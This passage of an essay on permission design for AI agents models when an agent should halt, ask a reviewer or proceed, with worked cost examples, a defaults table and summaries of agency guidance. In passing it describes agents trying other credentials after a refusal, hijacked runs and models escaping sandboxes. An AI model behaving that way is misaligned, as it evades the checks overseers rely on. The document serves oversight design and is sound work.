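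An agent that rejects job applicants overnight would very likely come under these rules in December 2027. One that deletes stale test data probably wouldn't, so its owner will still have to decide who reads its log.

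## How to choose between halting, asking and proceeding

Logging an agent's actions prevents almost none of the harm if nobody reads the log, and a tired reviewer stops few bad requests. A designer has to weigh both weaknesses against the work lost when the agent halts. In 1999, a Microsoft researcher worked out a lower-stakes version of this choice for a program that opened people's calendars.

### Act, ask or do nothing

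Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that worked inside Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or check the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 sample messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

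The best choice depends on what each outcome is worth to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. These invented values show how the method works:

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants a meeting, acting is worth *p* on average, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 0.4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.6*p*. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below one third, ask when it is between one third and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

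The same thresholds follow from a general rule. Suppose that moving to a bolder option gains *G* if the user wants the action and loses *L* if not. The bolder option is better when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

For the step from asking to acting, *G* is 0.2 and *L* is 0.8, so the threshold is again 0.8.

LookOut should never ask if questions annoy the user so much that asking is worth less than 0.625. Acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.625 when *p* is 62.5%, and above that point LookOut should act if it can't ask.

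The thresholds also change with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted window is more disruptive then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if help didn't come. Horvitz let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

Two of LookOut's behaviors would suit an agent. If the user ignored its question, it waited, then showed an apology and disappeared without acting. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing the day. An agent that isn't sure whether to delete the table "cust_tmp_2" could similarly rename it and leave the deletion to the engineer.

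### Adding a fallible reviewer and a log

LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answer settled the question. A reviewer at a permission boundary can approve something harmful by mistake, and an agent that proceeds may leave a record that lets somebody repair the damage. Both can go into the model, with halting set at 0 because the action doesn't run:

- Proceeding is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*h*.
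- Asking is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*h* − *a*.

Here *p* is the chance that the owner wants the action, *b* is its benefit, and *h* is the harm if the owner doesn't want it. *q* is the share of unwanted actions that the reviewer catches, *a* is the time and attention that asking takes, and *r* is the share of the harm that the record removes.

Suppose the overnight deletion is 97% likely to be what the engineer wants. Tidying the table is worth $10, deleting real customer records would cost $1,000, and each question costs $2. All of these values are invented, but the two catch rates are those of Anthropic's paid testers and its classifier:

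| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Halt | 0 |
| Proceed, and nobody reads the log (*r* = 0) | −20.3 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | −18.2 |
| Ask a reviewer that catches 89% | +4.4 |
| Proceed, and the record removes 90% of the harm | +6.7 |
| Proceed with an unread log, but *h* is only $20 | +9.1 |

Proceeding loses money even though the engineer probably wants the deletion, because a 3% chance of losing $1,000 costs $30 on average. Asking someone as inattentive as the testers recovers only about $2 of that. The better reviewer makes asking worthwhile. It is a model, so it is available at 2 a.m., and it would probably cost less than $2 a question. At ten cents a question, asking it would be worth $6.30.

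Relying on the record looks attractive if 90% of mistakes get repaired, but few unattended runs could reach that rate. Someone would have to read the record in time, recognize the mistake and repair it, succeeding about 97% of the time at each step.

Reducing the harm helps more than either. If a tested backup can restore the rows, a mistaken deletion might cost only $20. Proceeding is then worth $9.10 and asking the better reviewer is worth $7.60, because asking costs more than the harm it prevents. For this deletion, spending an hour testing the backup would probably help more than spending it on improving the approval prompt.

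#### How good the reviewer has to be

At *p* = 97%, asking beats halting only if the reviewer catches at least 74% of unwanted actions. Proceeding beats halting only if the record removes at least 68% of the harm.

A weak reviewer can make asking pointless at any value of *p*. With an unread log, asking can be the best choice for some *p* only if

*q* > *a*/*b* + *a*/*h*.

In the overnight example, the right-hand side is 20.2%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% falls short of this, so the agent should never ask. It should halt when *p* is below 99% and proceed when *p* is above 99%. With a reviewer that catches 89%, asking is best when *p* is between 93.3% and 99.8%.

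When *h* is large, the condition is roughly *q* > *a*/*b*. If the burden of asking is half the value of the action, the reviewer has to catch at least half of the unwanted actions. Many small requests don't meet this condition, which is a reason to settle them with a rule instead of a prompt.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include false blocks, where the reviewer refuses an action that the owner wants. If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of wanted actions, the value of asking falls by *pfb*. False blocks hardly matter in the overnight example, because the better reviewer would have to refuse 45% of wanted deletions before asking it was no better than halting. They matter more when the action is worth a lot, as with the storage for the online shop.

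It also assumes that *q* stays the same whichever agent sends the requests. If the agent and the reviewer are versions of the same model, shared mistakes might lower the catch rate from 89% to 70%. Asking would then be worth −1.3, so the agent should halt.

Attackers cause a bigger problem. Because *p* is an average over many requests, a value of 97% is nearly useless for judging a run that someone has hijacked. LookOut estimated *p* separately from each message, and a permission system can do something similar by treating requests as riskier once the agent has read an untrusted web page.

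The agent's own estimate of *p* is unreliable. If it estimates 99.5% when the true figure is 97%, it will expect to gain about $5 by proceeding but will lose about $20 on average. An overeager agent is likely to make this mistake. The designer should therefore set the thresholds in advance, using records of what owners wanted.

Halting may also cost money. If a halt leaves the customer records split between two tables and the repair costs $25, halting is worth −$25, and even proceeding with an unread log is better. A designer can avoid that choice by creating safe stopping points.

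The model doesn't distinguish between halting the run and refusing one action. If the agent refuses one action and continues, it can still do the remaining chores, worth *C*, but it may find a workaround that does harm *h*, with probability *w*. Continuing is better than halting when *C* > *wh*. If the remaining chores are worth $30 and a harmful workaround would do $1,000 of damage, the agent should continue only if the chance of such a workaround is below 3%. Narrow credentials make continuing more attractive because they reduce both *w* and *h*.

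### A default for each situation

Few companies can estimate these quantities for every action, but they can usually tell what kind of event has occurred, whether the action is easy to undo, and whether somebody is available to answer. Each of these factors affects the model predictably.

When a rule refuses an action, somebody has already decided against it, so *p* is close to zero. A crashed check doesn't change *p*, unless an attacker could have caused the crash. When no rule covers an action, *p* is uncertain. When a question gets no reply, *p* doesn't change but *q* is zero. If the software treats silence as approval, asking is worth −22.3 in the overnight example, which is worse than proceeding at once because asking the question also lowers the total.

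Reversibility determines how much of *h* is left after a repair. An action counts as easy to undo only if somebody has tested the way back, a mistake would come to light in time, and nothing leaves the system. These defaults follow:

| Event | Easy to undo | Hard to undo, person present | Hard to undo, nobody present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule refuses the action | Refuse and continue | Refuse and continue | Refuse and continue |
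| The check breaks | Retry, then proceed and record | Retry, then ask | Retry, then refuse and continue |
| No rule covers the action | Proceed and record | Ask | Refuse, continue and save the request |
| A question gets no reply | Proceed only if the owner agreed to this in advance | Ask somebody else | Refuse, continue and save the request |
| Repeated refusals or signs of hijacking | Halt at a safe point | Halt at a safe point | Halt at a safe point |

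When a permission check breaks, an agent may proceed only if attackers can't exploit the breakdown. If it asks for approval instead, the request needs a route that doesn't depend on the check.

In the overnight run, the database rejects the credential. This case falls in the top row, so the deletion doesn't go ahead. No rule covers the second token, using it could do permanent damage, and the engineer is asleep, so the software also refuses to let the agent use that token and saves the request for the morning. The agent continues its other tasks. If it keeps trying other credentials, the software halts the run.

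An emergency such as the full disk doesn't fit the table, so the designer should write a capped allow rule for it in advance.

### What governments and companies recommend

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that systems be fail-safe by default, with agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also recommend that agents keep working partially when some functions fail, so stopping need not end the whole run.

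A rule to stop when uncertain works only when the uncertainty is detected. The agencies themselves warn that developers typically don't train language models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The rule is more reliable if the surrounding software applies it, for instance by stopping when no policy matches a call or the permission check returns an error.

On most other points, the agencies' advice is similar to the table's. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes.

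Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) bases its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on the view that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework's first version in January, and version 1.5 followed in May. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for any others that users choose, such as purchases above a certain amount. It recommends denying an action if supervisors are unreachable, or if the action is new and no approval policy covers it. This default matches the right-hand column of the table but is stricter about actions that are easy to undo.

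IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that a high approval rate is. IMDA suggests tracking response times too, and very short ones are stronger evidence because nobody can read a long command in half a second.

#### Companies that sort actions by risk

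Dayos, a business software company described in IMDA's framework, comes closest to applying the model. It scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. These criteria correspond roughly to *h*, *r*, and the quality and burden of asking.

About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, need no engineer. The agent proposes a solution, the user who raised the ticket confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases to customers.

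Dayos treats everything in its first group as fully reversible, which seems too optimistic. An administrator can reset a password again, but if the first reset gave an impostor access to somebody's email, the impostor may have read it long before the audit. The company should judge whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the setting it changed.

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which also appears in IMDA's framework, reads files without asking but requests approval for edits, shell commands and network access. Approval for edits lasts one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. If riskier actions should get shorter approvals, shell commands should have the shorter one, since they can do far more than an edit. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has allowed that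 pattern before.

Huang and Zhou put more weight on containment. They describe nested limits on files, network access, requests to other services and spending, and argue that Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox bounds the damage. In the model, such limits put a ceiling on *h*, which helps even when the estimate of *p* is wrong. Their claim about the sandbox is a little strong, since models have escaped from sandboxes, but a spending cap enforced by a bank would still hold after an escape.

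#### Watching instead of approving

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a standard for government agents on 4 June. The agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* gives the example of "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which agents run on their own while people observe and step in when needed. The agent proceeds, and somebody reads its record during the run. This can work in a staffed control room, but *r* would be close to zero on an unattended run.

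Australia's cyber agency has continued to recommend prior approval. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and require approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. On 11 August, after an agent behaved in unintended ways, it told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

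Permission checks select only a small set of an agent's actions for human review, and an agent can wait for an answer about one deletion however fast it reads. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, an article for security professionals, rejects human review of fast agents altogether. It argues that a reviewer becomes a vulnerability when an agent processes thousands of data points a second. That is true if the reviewer has to follow everything the agent does, but it is a weaker objection to having a person approve selected actions.

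### One strict default or several

These recommendations differ on how much a designer should rely on sorting actions by risk. One approach applies a strict default to every uncertain action, while the other lets low-risk actions run and saves refusals and questions for the rest.

A strict default is easier to build and test. Nobody has to predict how harmful each action is, and an engineer can break the check and see whether every action stops. Any classification of actions by harm will also have gaps because, as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975, designers overlook things. Huang and Zhou add that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain.

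The case for several defaults is that most requests are harmless, so strictness wastes a lot of useful work. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, all with the overnight example's values of *p*, *b* and *a*. A mistake costs $20 in 950 of them and $1,000 in the other 50, and nobody reads the log:

| Default | Total value |
|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Ask about everything, with a reviewer who catches 13.6% | about $5,900 |
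| Proceed with everything | about $7,600 |
| Proceed with the 950 and refuse the 50 | about $8,600 |
| Proceed with the 950 and ask about the 50, with a reviewer that catches 89% | about $8,900 |

Sorting the requests works best, and even sorting them poorly would be better than refusing them all. Asking about every request works worse than never asking, even without counting the users who would switch the prompts off.

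Refusing every request becomes the better choice if the worst action is harmful enough. Suppose one of the 1,000 requests could delete a company's production database and its backups, at a cost of $1 million, and the software wrongly classifies it as easy to undo. Proceeding with that request costs about $30,000 on average, more than three times the total gain from the other 999. With these values, refusing everything is better if more than about one request in 3,500 is a misclassified action this harmful.

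Actions that could ruin the company should be behind an enforced boundary that doesn't depend on anyone classifying a request correctly, such as a credential that can't delete databases. Within that boundary, defaults based on risk make better use of the agent. Leaving an agent's autonomy undefined is worse than either approach. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, advice for software teams in the US Department of War, warns that the tool's own default then decides it.

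#### Starting strict and loosening later

A new deployment has no record for estimating *p*, so it makes sense to start with a strict default and relax it one type of action at a time. The six agencies recommend expanding autonomy gradually in this way and withdrawing it after failures.

The model gives a rough idea of how much evidence each step requires. With an unread log, proceeding beats halting when *p* is above *h*/(*b* + *h*). Suppose an engineer checks *n* independent requests of one type and finds that the owner wanted every one. The engineer can be 95% confident that *p* is above a threshold *p*\* once (*p*\*)ⁿ is below 0.05. For an action worth $10:

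| Harm if unwanted | *p* needed to proceed | Wanted requests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 67% | 8 |
| $1,000 | 99% | about 300 |
| $1 million | 99.999% | about 300,000 |

The engineer has to check what each action did, because reflexive approvals are very weak evidence that the actions were safe. A clean record also doesn't protect against an attacker who arrives later, so these numbers are minimums.

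Eight checks take an afternoon, and a busy team could get through 300 in a few weeks, but nobody will check 300,000 deletions one by one. So an agent shouldn't be able to earn permission through good behaviour for an action that could cost $1 million. A person should carry out that action, using a credential the agent can't reach.
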